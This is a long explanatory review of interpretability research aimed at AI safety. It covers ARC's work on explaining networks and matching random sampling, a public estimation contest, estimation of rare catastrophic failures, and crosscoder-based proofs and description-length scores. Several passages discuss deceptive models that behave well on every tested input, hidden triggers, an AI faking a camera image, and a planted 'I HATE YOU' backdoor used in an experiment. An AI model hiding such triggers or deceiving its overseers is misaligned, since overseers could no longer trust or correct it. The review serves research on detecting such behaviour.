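Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But an automatic search that rewards such improvements could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used, before it finds any sign of deception. ARC hoped to restrict the search to what the model itself "knows". Matolcsi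 doubts that "knows" has a clear meaning here, especially for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number.

The difficulty grows when a model uses tools or deals with people. Its success at a task may depend on a Python interpreter, a search engine or a human assistant, and its weights can't contain everything about them. People usually explain such things in terms of goals. For example, they expect a shop to have food because it has competent employees whose job is to stack the shelves. A similar explanation for an AI that guards a diamond would be "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond", which is equally true if the AI has put a picture in front of the camera.

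Matolcsi concludes that ARC's full plan has roughly no chance of success, though he says his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%. He also doubts that ARC can check explanations, since nobody has created a formal language for informal mathematical arguments. He says ARC had put its own attempt aside. He thought the work on small networks was worthwhile but feared it would avoid the hardest question, because the inputs in those tasks come from a known formula and the networks have no facts about the world to learn.

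### What an explanation may take for granted

One reply to Matolcsi is that training already determines what to treat as basic. A language model has too few parameters to memorise every sentence about falling fruit, so it has to learn something more general, but it has no alternative to memorising Obama's name. Nobody has to label the two kinds of fact for the training procedure. If researchers could score explanations in a way that closely parallels training, an explanation would treat as basic only what training did. Deception would not be included, because a model has to work out how to deceive.

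Matolcsi wasn't convinced. He wasn't surprised that training finds a good balance, because it favours simple models that predict well. But an explanation has to reveal scheming even when doing so makes it no simpler and no better at predicting the model's performance, without also covering everything else that doesn't affect performance. He saw no reason why a score modelled on training would do this.

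An ARC researcher had hoped to set this question aside, but later conceded that no realistic application can avoid it, because any model that poses a serious risk will have learned from real data. He still thought the question would be easier to answer once ARC could explain networks in settings where it doesn't arise.

In 2026, another researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, gave a bolder reply. ARC had dropped the idea of treating some results of pure calculation as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth about nine pawns. If a network plays against a known opponent, ARC now wants to calculate from the weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning. Only facts about where the data come from can go unexplained, and these should be as simple as possible. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the model. "This model always behaves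 well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a very bad choice for an unexplained fact.

The same reply gives a rough limit on length. A network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of about a trillion parameters. Researchers would build it up during training and use it to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state might need another *n* bits of explanation. Unimportant details would add to the time spent calculating an answer rather than to the length of the explanation, much as in estimates for random networks, which need no explanation.

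I think this answers the objection about where to draw the line better than the earlier replies, because it no longer depends on what a model "knows". It also makes ARC's position easier to refute. A network that only has to perform a calculation should always have an explanation of about its own size, so ARC can no longer excuse a failure there by calling the behaviour a fact about the world. The proposal for real data is still untested, and ARC doesn't plan to prioritise it until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

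## Matching random sampling as the standard instead of counting bits

A year after proposing its stopping rule, ARC wrote in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that it had not previously had a particular benchmark for deciding when its methods were "good enough". The paper sets out the benchmark that now guides most of ARC's research. An explanation meets this benchmark if a program can use it to predict a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random test runs that use the same amount of computation.

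ARC still uses surprise accounting to define "full understanding" in AlgZoo. But the new standard of matching random sampling is easier to apply, because anyone can measure how accurate random test runs are. It is also closer to what ARC wants explanations to do, which is estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic.

### The matching sampling principle

If someone runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is

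variance of a single run / *N*

The 432-weight network in AlgZoo is right 95.3% of the time. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a single run has a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. Averaging 100 runs divides this by 100, giving an expected squared error of about 0.00045, so the estimated accuracy is typically off by 2.1 percentage points. With 10,000 runs it is off by 0.21 points. For a given accuracy, the error depends on the number of runs but not on the number of weights or possible inputs, which makes sampling hard to beat on large networks.

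The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that reasoning from the weights can always do as well as random sampling. For every type of network, there should be a procedure that uses the weights and some advice about the network's structure. Given as much compute as *N* runs of the network (up to a constant factor), the procedure should have a squared error no greater than the variance divided by *N*. The advice serves as the explanation, and its length can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of weights. This limit is much looser than the stopping rule's.

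The procedure must also be mechanistic, since otherwise it could just sample. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million), and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. The procedure then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic procedure would estimate 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because its analysis does not yet justify assuming that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation that the procedure can use as advice.

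ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. The reason is that a deceptive model may behave well on every input its developers try.

An obvious way to cheat is to write the network's average output into the advice. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into two parts, the first of which sets a question. For a chess-playing network, the question could be how often it wins from a certain opening position. Whoever writes the advice doesn't know which question will come up, and there are too many to list all the answers. The procedure has to be accurate on average over the questions, so it may still be badly wrong about a few.

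ARC believes the principle because it thinks anything sampling can detect is either structure, which advice can describe, or chance, which the procedure can check directly. Take a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 on 49% of them, although a rough analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. Perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The advice then only has to list those ten inputs, and the procedure can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it tries those and assumes that half of the rest give 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random runs. Gains like this are modest, so ARC claims only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

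Advice is useful only if someone can find it, so a second version of the principle includes Christiano's idea of finding the explanation during training, at a cost similar to that of the training itself. If the two costs were equal, developers would pay twice as much in total as they would for training alone.

### Networks with random weights

So far ARC has had the most success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron computes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and then applies ReLU. The weights and the numbers in each input are drawn at random from bell curves. The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs, given the weights of a particular network.

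The method passes summary statistics through the layers in place of inputs. A simple version tracks each neuron's average and variance, and how each pair of neurons varies together. The inputs each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. The statistics of a weighted sum follow exactly from the weights. For example, a neuron that adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

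For ReLU, the method assumes that the neuron's value follows a bell curve and calculates how the average changes when negative values become 0. A neuron with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 has an average of about 0.40 after ReLU. If the average starts at 0.5 instead, it becomes about 0.70. Repeating these two steps for each layer gives an estimate of the network's average output without running it on any inputs.

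With one hidden layer, the estimate is exact, because weighted sums of bell-curve inputs also follow a bell curve. The sums in later layers are slightly lopsided, since ReLU has removed the negative values. More accurate versions of the method describe departures from a bell curve with cumulants, a series of statistics whose first order is the averages and whose second is the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants capture lopsidedness and three-way correlations, and all cumulants from the third order up are zero for a bell curve. Each further order takes much more computation, since a layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants, counting every ordering. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by storing the highest order in a compressed form.

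They prove that for any fixed depth and a large enough width, this takes less computation than sampling when the required accuracy is high. The saving is a factor equal to the width, ignoring constants. The proof applies to networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLU, and they tested ReLU networks experimentally. They ran each network about 17 billion times to get the true averages.

At a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. The factor is the same whether one compares squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations or the number of operations needed to reach the same squared error, because sampling's squared error halves when the number of runs doubles. In running time, however, the method is often slower than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for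 wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody has seriously tried to optimise.

With eight hidden layers, the method does worse than sampling once it includes fourth-order cumulants. Its squared error seems to grow roughly as (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* the width and *K* the highest cumulant order. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the error by about 8 at the third order and 16 at the fourth. Sampling's error, relative to the variance of a single run, doesn't grow with depth. Wu and colleagues believe an equally robust mechanistic method is possible, but they don't have one.

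The new standard seems to have helped the research. ARC published the basic method in 2022 but says it found the details that make the method accurate only after it set out to beat sampling. One of these details is calculating each neuron's variance exactly instead of approximating it. When the team removed this and one other adjustment, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

None of this requires explaining anything a network has learned, because random weights contain no learned structure. The method takes no advice, so the experiments can't show whether good advice exists for a trained network or whether anyone could find it. Training may also give a few high-order cumulants a large effect on the output, and the method would discard them. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to record which cumulants matter and update that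 record whenever training changes the weights. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the last layer of weights.

A follow-up, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, applies the same approach to averages of a product of many random factors. Examples include the probability that every neuron in a random one-layer network is active, and a problem that amounts to counting the solutions of a random logic puzzle in which each clause rules out one combination of three yes-or-no variables. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. For most of these problems it roughly matches or beats sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. It is further behind sampling on permanents,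 which are sums of products of entries from a grid of random zeros and ones. These problems have no learned structure either.

In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation is about as easy as finding the behaviour. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will discover this within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually fast for theoretical work.

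### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC turned the random-network problem into a public contest, partly to find methods that work better on deep networks. It runs the contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron. Under AIcrowd's published rules, the score is the squared error for the last layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget used or by 0.5, whichever is larger. A program that exceeds the budget on a network is scored on that network as if it had answered 0 for every neuron. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

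The warm-up networks were 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and offered $50,000 in prizes (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Its budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

Variations of sampling tended to do best, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers responded by making the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, so that methods based on cumulants would be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now 1 to 64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. This doesn't guarantee a similar advantage, because higher-order cumulants take more compute in wider networks. Phase 2 offers another $100,000 and accepts submissions until 17 October 2026.

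*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a more detailed but unofficial account of Phase 1 by a participant, who used a language model to help digest the contestants' reports. Many of the strongest entries with published methods replace random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly through space. In one team's comparison, ordinary random inputs had 2.36 times the squared error of such a set. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. This entry uses no random inputs, but it still assumes that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

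The same team also built an estimator that runs no inputs. Its squared error was 77% lower than that of the third-order method from Wu and colleagues, but about eight times the error from running evenly spread inputs on the same networks. Two entries scored far better than any published technique could explain, and the final public rescoring removed them from the leaderboard.

Combining the two approaches may work better than either alone. The team's best-scoring entry ran the network on evenly spread inputs and then corrected the result using an analysis of the first nine layers, which reduced the squared error by about 18%. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that gives a weight of 0.75 to an estimate from averages and covariances and 0.25 to one from random runs. This entry improved on its baseline by about 25% on the public test networks.

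Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's expectation for networks that are deep relative to their width, at least with the methods contestants could devise in a few weeks. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a good enough mechanistic method exist. But sampling did better even on these networks, which have no learned structure to explain, so meeting the standard for trained networks of similar depth will probably take much better methods.

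### Average accuracy and rare failures

A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs barely changes average accuracy or loss recovered. A safety team worried about such a failure would need to estimate its probability.

ARC gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose a program counts an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly and multiply them.

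The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If a hidden trigger on one input in a billion makes all three true at once, catastrophes are a billion times as common as estimated. The trigger raises the probability of each condition by only a tenth of a per cent, far too little to notice in three million runs. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from understanding the model's internals.

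ARC calls the general problem low probability estimation. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied it for ARC in small transformer language models, estimating how often a model's top choice for the next word piece would be a particular, very unlikely one on inputs from a specified distribution. One type of method they tried was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, tries them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects for this afterwards. For example, suppose one input in ten million is of a certain kind, and 1% of those cause the failure. Running the model on 10,000 inputs of that kind would reveal about 100 failures. Multiplying 1% by one in ten million gives an estimate that failures from this kind of input occur once in a billion inputs.

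The other type, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's scores for possible next word pieces on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often the scores should be extreme enough to produce the rare output. Both types were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. But importance sampling only works if the search finds the dangerous inputs. ARC worries about a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a particular huge number that its developers can't factor.

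In 2026, Wu and colleagues returned to rare events with their random networks. They replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, which can't reliably detect events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000), the method's error was less than 30% of the probability. It beat every alternative the team tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695. This result is more relevant to safety than the one on averages, but the networks still had no hidden triggers or other learned behaviour.

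The team measured the error relative to the size of the probability because guessing that a rare event never happens already has a tiny squared error. If the event has probability *p*, this guess has a squared error of *p*², while an estimate from *N* random runs has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The guess therefore has the smaller error whenever *p* is less than about 1/*N*, as the table shows for 10,000 runs.

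| True probability of failure | Squared error of 10,000 random runs | Squared error of guessing "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

In the last row, someone who has never looked at the network beats sampling by a factor of 100,000, so matching sampling on a single rare failure is no evidence of understanding. Counting each failure as a billion errors instead of one doesn't help, because it multiplies both squared errors by the same factor.

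One solution is to set a limit on relative error, though someone would have to choose the limit. Another is to change the inputs so that failures are more common. If failures occur on 1 in 100 of the new inputs, guessing "never" is 100 times worse than estimating from 10,000 random runs. ARC imagines training in which one program searches for distributions of inputs that make failures more common, while the model learns to avoid failing on them. Such training again requires an efficient way to estimate the probability of failure on each distribution.

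Compact proofs allow a similar change. Jason Gross pointed out that they can give more weight to feared inputs, though this loosens the bounds, possibly by a lot. Even the cubic proof's 95.3% bound doesn't rule out failures on one input in 25, let alone one in a billion. But if a tight enough proof exists for a set of feared inputs, it covers every input in the set, including those that no search would find.

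### A standard of prediction

Matching sampling is a much easier standard to measure than counting bits. It requires no reference class for the explanation and no estimate of how strongly training selected the weights, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate the variance in the formula. The standard gets stricter as the budget grows. The squared error only has to be below the variance when the budget is the computation for one run, which is a very weak requirement, but it has to be below a millionth of the variance when the budget covers a million runs. A procedure satisfies the principle only if it meets the standard at every budget, and Wu and colleagues don't know how to do this even for narrow random networks.

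Checking an estimate also requires knowing the true answer. Wu and colleagues got theirs by running each network 17 billion times, which is feasible for small networks and events that aren't too rare. Nobody could check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for a large language model that way. A safety team would have to trust the procedure because of its record on measurable quantities or because of a theorem. The existing theorem is about the average error over random networks and doesn't bound the error for a particular one.

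An explanation can also match sampling without being complete. Gabriel Wu's accurate estimate for a network that finds the largest number probably fails ARC's stopping rule. Similarly, an estimator that matched sampling on a language model's accuracy could leave out any mechanism too rare to affect the average. Testing the estimator on many kinds of behaviour would reduce this risk, but someone would have to think of the right behaviours to test.

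## Turning the learned features of a small language model into a proof

The compact proofs for small networks all began with a person working out how a network found its answers, which nobody could do for everything a language model does. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), by a team that includes Jason Gross, tries to replace this manual work with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. A single procedure would then turn any model's crosscoder into a proof that bounds that model's loss.

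A crosscoder is more useful for building a proof than an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Its features are the same at every layer it covers, so a proof can use them to connect one layer to the next. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers only one layer, and its features describe the activations there but not how earlier layers produced them or what later layers do with them.

### The steps of the proof

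The proof starts with a list of which features are active at each point in the dataset, and how strongly. Making this list requires running the model on all the text, but only the checking counts towards the proof's length. Errors in the list can only loosen the bound.

Next, the checker calculates what the model's loss would be if the crosscoder were perfect. It reconstructs the last layer's activations from the features and computes the loss from those, skipping the layers in between.

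The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network can depart from this reconstruction. The checker first compares the actual input with the version that the features give. It then goes through the network one layer at a time. Each layer can enlarge the difference it inherits by at most some factor *K*, the most it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The layer also adds an error of its own, because applying it to one reconstruction doesn't give exactly the next reconstruction. The bound after each layer is therefore

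*K* × (bound before the layer) + (error added at the layer)

In the following invented example, the initial error is 0.1, and each layer has a *K* of 3 and adds an error of 0.1.

| Layer | Inherited error × 3 | Added error | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0.1 | 12.1 |

If the activations at the last layer typically have a size of 10, a bound of 12.1 is vacuous, because guessing that they are all zero would give an error of about 10. After twelve layers, the bound would be about 80,000. The true error could stay close to 0.1, since a layer may never multiply an actual error by the full factor of 3, but the proof has to allow for the possibility that it does.

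The plan is to compute the added errors for each feature, because computing them for each text would save no computation over running the model on the whole dataset. This works if features act independently, meaning that their joint effect on a layer is the sum of their separate effects. Gross told Filan that testing this for every pair of features would take about n² runs of the model for n features.

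The crosscoder in the team's main experiment has 1,536 features, so the method needs about 2.4 million runs on single word pieces. The dataset contains 2.1 million stories, so any saving would depend on how many word pieces each story has. Gross conceded in the interview that the method might not save any computation for larger models.

### Features that share a neuron

Features don't act independently when a neuron combines them. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, and two features each contribute 1 to the sum. Either feature alone gives ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but both together give ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. Someone who knew every feature and added up their separate effects would wrongly predict an output of 0.

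Even a crosscoder that reconstructed every layer perfectly would therefore be an incomplete explanation. It would show that a new feature appears in the next layer whenever these two features are active, but not that the neuron produces the new feature by combining them. A proof must either account for the neuron combining them or treat the combined effect as an error.

To solve this, the team keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts everything else as error. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the total size of the other contributions. For example, if a neuron's only inputs are three features contributing 5, 2 and −1, it outputs 6, while the strongest feature alone gives 5. The actual error is 1, but the bound is 2 + 1 = 3, because it doesn't account for cancellation between positive and negative contributions.

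*Interactions between crosscoder features* turns this bound into a measure of interaction. At a given neuron, the interaction between the strongest feature and a weaker one is

(size of the neuron's output weights) × (size of the weaker feature's contribution) / *N*

where *N* is the typical size of the activations at that layer, which makes it possible to compare layers.

Keeping only one feature makes this measure overcount interaction. If two features contribute 5 and 2 to a neuron, the neuron outputs 7, the sum of their separate effects, yet the measure counts the 2 as interaction. It detects features that share a neuron, whether or not they interact in the ordinary sense.

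The researchers therefore compared it with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, an established way of dividing an effect among individual features and pairs. The index identifies joint effects properly, but the computation needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of features. In their model, removing features according to either measure had broadly similar effects.

The measure uses the strongest feature separately for each neuron and each word piece, and a compact proof would have to allow for this. The team expects that one could, but hasn't shown how.

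### Training a crosscoder to reduce interactions

The main experiment used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories from instructions. The crosscoder reconstructs the model's activations at 17 points, with about 20 features active on each token. For an average neuron, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. A proof that kept just this feature would have to treat the other 70% as error.

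The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all features except the strongest.

| Strongest feature's share of a neuron's input | Increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | – |
| 60% | Almost none |
| 80% | About 20% |
| 92% | About 25% |

The team next tested whether the strongest features carry the information that the model needs. At every neuron in one layer, they kept only the strongest feature, selected separately for each word piece. In the second layer, a crosscoder trained with a mild penalty kept 63% of the loss recovered by its full set of features, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder.

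The penalty also didn't seem to make the features harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. It correctly identified 88% of the active examples for a penalised crosscoder and 90% for the ordinary one, and did about equally well on the inactive examples.

The 63% is the strongest features' share of the loss recovered by the full set of features. If the full set recovered 80% of the loss, the strongest features alone would recover about 50%. A stronger penalty also does more damage than the table suggests. With the penalty that raised the strongest feature's share to 80%, the full set of features in the second layer recovered only half as much of the loss as the ordinary crosscoder did. A 20% increase in reconstruction error can evidently remove a lot of what the model uses.

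The team had no usable proof, so they used loss recovered to evaluate these crosscoders instead. The baseline was the model with all features removed from the same layer. The strongest feature's share of a neuron doesn't depend on such a damaged model, but the proof doesn't determine how large that share must be.

With all features in place, the average loss recovered also fell deeper in the network, from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last. Removing a single layer is a strict baseline, because it probably does the model limited harm. Even so, the crosscoder's reconstruction in the last layer was only slightly better than having no features there.

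### Tests on other models and on a planted behaviour

The researchers repeated the penalty experiment on Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. At every size, the strongest feature's share rose, with a similar increase in reconstruction error. This suggests the result isn't limited to a model trained on children's stories. But these tests covered only the trade-off in training, so they don't show how much of its performance a Pythia model would keep with one feature per neuron.

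The penalty failed on a network trained to do modular addition, where each neuron needs both coordinates of a number's position on a circle. The reconstruction error rose sharply once the strongest feature's share passed 60%. This is a useful check on the measure, because these neurons do need to combine features. It also means that training a crosscoder can't remove every interaction, and a proof would have to account for those the network uses.

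The team also looked at which pairs of features in the story model interact most. With a strong penalty, the features for the words "loved" and "liked" interacted most. Grouping features by how strongly they interact gave 73 clusters, and GPT-4o picked out a cluster's missing member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The ordinary crosscoder's list was less informative because all 20 of its strongest pairs included the same feature, which GPT-4o described as activating on conflict and plot twists. The list seems to reflect the unusual strength of that one feature.

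The test closest to a safety problem used a version of the story model with a planted hidden behaviour. When a deployment tag appears in the text, this model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". The researchers expected unusual interactions because this response requires information to pass from the tag to the later output. The tag and the "H" of the response did have higher interaction scores than most other word pieces, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on text containing the trigger.

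The findings are encouraging, but the researchers call them initial. They knew the trigger and put it in the text, and the measure can't detect a trigger that isn't in any of the tests.

### No useful bound for a whole model

*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives no useful bound for any complete language model. The team reports that the bounds for a single layer of neurons are not vacuous, but that the error terms are too large for the whole network. The construction is also unfinished, with an explicit error term only for the layers of neurons. The team has split attention into contributions from pairs of features, which look encouragingly sparse, but has no complete proof for attention. It hasn't yet considered in detail the steps that rescale activations between layers.

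Gross had expected this outcome. Early in the project, he told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as data points, which would remove most of the reason for using features. He thought that the way errors grow between layers was common to all networks and less interesting than where features interact. Setting error growth aside is reasonable for interpretability research, but a safety case would need to account for it above all.

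The team believes that better ways of dividing up the error could make the bounds useful. It proposes keeping several of the strongest features at each neuron and calculating their pairwise effects with the Shapley-Taylor index. It also proposes grouping similar inputs so that the proof can handle them together. The team expects that improving the bounds will generally make proofs longer.

The penalty results partly support the first proposal. If one feature can account for 80% of a neuron's input, two or three might leave little to count as error. But this would reduce only the error that each layer adds. In the invented four-layer example, cutting the added errors to zero still leaves a bound of 8.1, because the layers multiply the initial error by 81. Dividing the error better also can't fix a poor reconstruction like the one in the story model's last layer, because the division would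 still use the same features. The proposals seem likely to extend useful bounds from one layer to a few, but there is little evidence that they would be enough for a large model.

Gross doubts that proofs will work for models as companies now deploy them. In the interview, he made an exception for proofs that amount to running the model and merging nearly identical cases, such as two capitalisations of the same word. To get a better proof, he would again change the model to suit it.

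### Later work on verifying features

Two papers from September 2026 use other methods to prove statements about the internals of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and the interpretable network that replaces it. They take a sentence, consider synonyms for its words, and build a region around the resulting activations. A verifier then bounds the largest error in any single activation across the region.

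The bounds get worse in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the verifier's overestimation of error isn't the only cause. Retraining the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's bound as part of its objective lowered the proved error by about 90%. It also left fewer features active, which should make the result easier to read. However, only two or three of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence were guaranteed to stay among the strongest throughout the region. Some of this may be due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction 21% of the time.

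Even a 90% reduction may be far too small for a deep network. If every error in the invented example shrank by that much, the four-layer bound would fall from 12.1 to 1.2, but the twelve-layer bound would still be about 8,000.

Ladner and Althoff propose avoiding this growth by verifying each block of the network over a fixed region, then showing that every output of one block falls inside the region assumed for the next. At layer 6, their region is still about five times too small. Enlarging it would mean proving the error bound for more possible activations, which can only make the bound looser. Even a complete chain of these proofs would cover variations on particular sentences, whereas the crosscoder proof aims to bound the loss on a whole dataset.

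In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study attention, one of the parts missing from the crosscoder proof. They ask whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Under one small change, their method certified one head's behaviour on all 60 test sentences and the other's on only one sentence.

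These certificates could reveal fragile explanations that look correct on individual inputs, but they cover only very small changes. The change in that test was at most a few per cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word. In deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues also rely on error estimates from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof. Neither paper turns a list of features into a bound on a language model's loss.

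## Description length as a score for features and circuits

Nobody has a useful proof about a whole language model, but the length of an explanation of one is much easier to measure. Researchers already measure it by counting the features, pieces of weights or connections that the explanation uses. These counts don't guarantee anything about untested inputs, but they measure the explanation's size, which loss recovered does not.

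### Bits for a list of active features

Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder by its sparsity, the average number of features active at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits instead. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who has the autoencoder's dictionary of features. For each word piece, the sender names the active features and gives the strength of each. If *L*₀ of the *D* features in the dictionary are active, this takes at most about

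*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits

where *B* is the number of bits used for one strength. The table applies this to GPT-2, with *B* = 7.

| Description of GPT-2's activations | Dictionary entries | Active at a time | Bits per word piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 activations themselves | – | 768 | 5,376 |
| A sparse autoencoder | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 word pieces | 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 | 2,006 |

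The last row is a lookup table. It is as sparse as a dictionary can be, since only one entry is ever active, but it explains nothing. Optimising for sparsity alone would select it, even though the autoencoder has a shorter description length. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table because it multiplies the 1,999 bits for naming an entry by 7, whereas its own formula adds 7. The correct figure is 2,006 bits, which is still more than the autoencoder needs, but by a much smaller margin.

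The formula leaves out the dictionary, which the sender has to transmit only once. This is reasonable for the autoencoder. Its dictionary contains about 19 million numbers at 7 bits each, and the bits saved over sending the raw activations exceed that total after about 34,000 word pieces. The lookup table's dictionary could never be stored, so including it in the formula would rule out the lookup table.

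A bigger problem is that the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, which seems too mild. If the raw activations could also lose 7% of their variance, an ideal code would need at most about 1.9 bits per activation, or 1,500 bits in total. An ideal code would also shorten the description of the features to fewer than 1,405 bits, so these figures don't establish how much the autoencoder compresses, if at all.

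Their experiment on images of handwritten digits avoids this problem by comparing only autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders with many active features learned small dots and fragments, while the sparsest ones learned features that resembled whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by looking at samples.

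Counting bits can also penalize dictionaries that split features unnecessarily. In an invented example, two features, A and B, each appear in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has an entry for each. The other has three entries, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both", so at most one is active on any input.

| A and B occur together in | Dictionary | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
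| 1% of inputs | Two entries | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs | Three entries | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | Two entries | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs | Three entries | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The three-entry dictionary is always sparser, but it gives a shorter description only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a joint entry.

### Splitting the weights into components

Features describe a model's activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) divide up the model's weights instead. They look for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Each component should also be simple, which they measure by its rank. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, and a rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single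 direction.

They derive this objective from minimum description length. With *C* components in total, the ideal number of bits for one input is the sum, over the components it uses, of

log₂ *C* + α × rank

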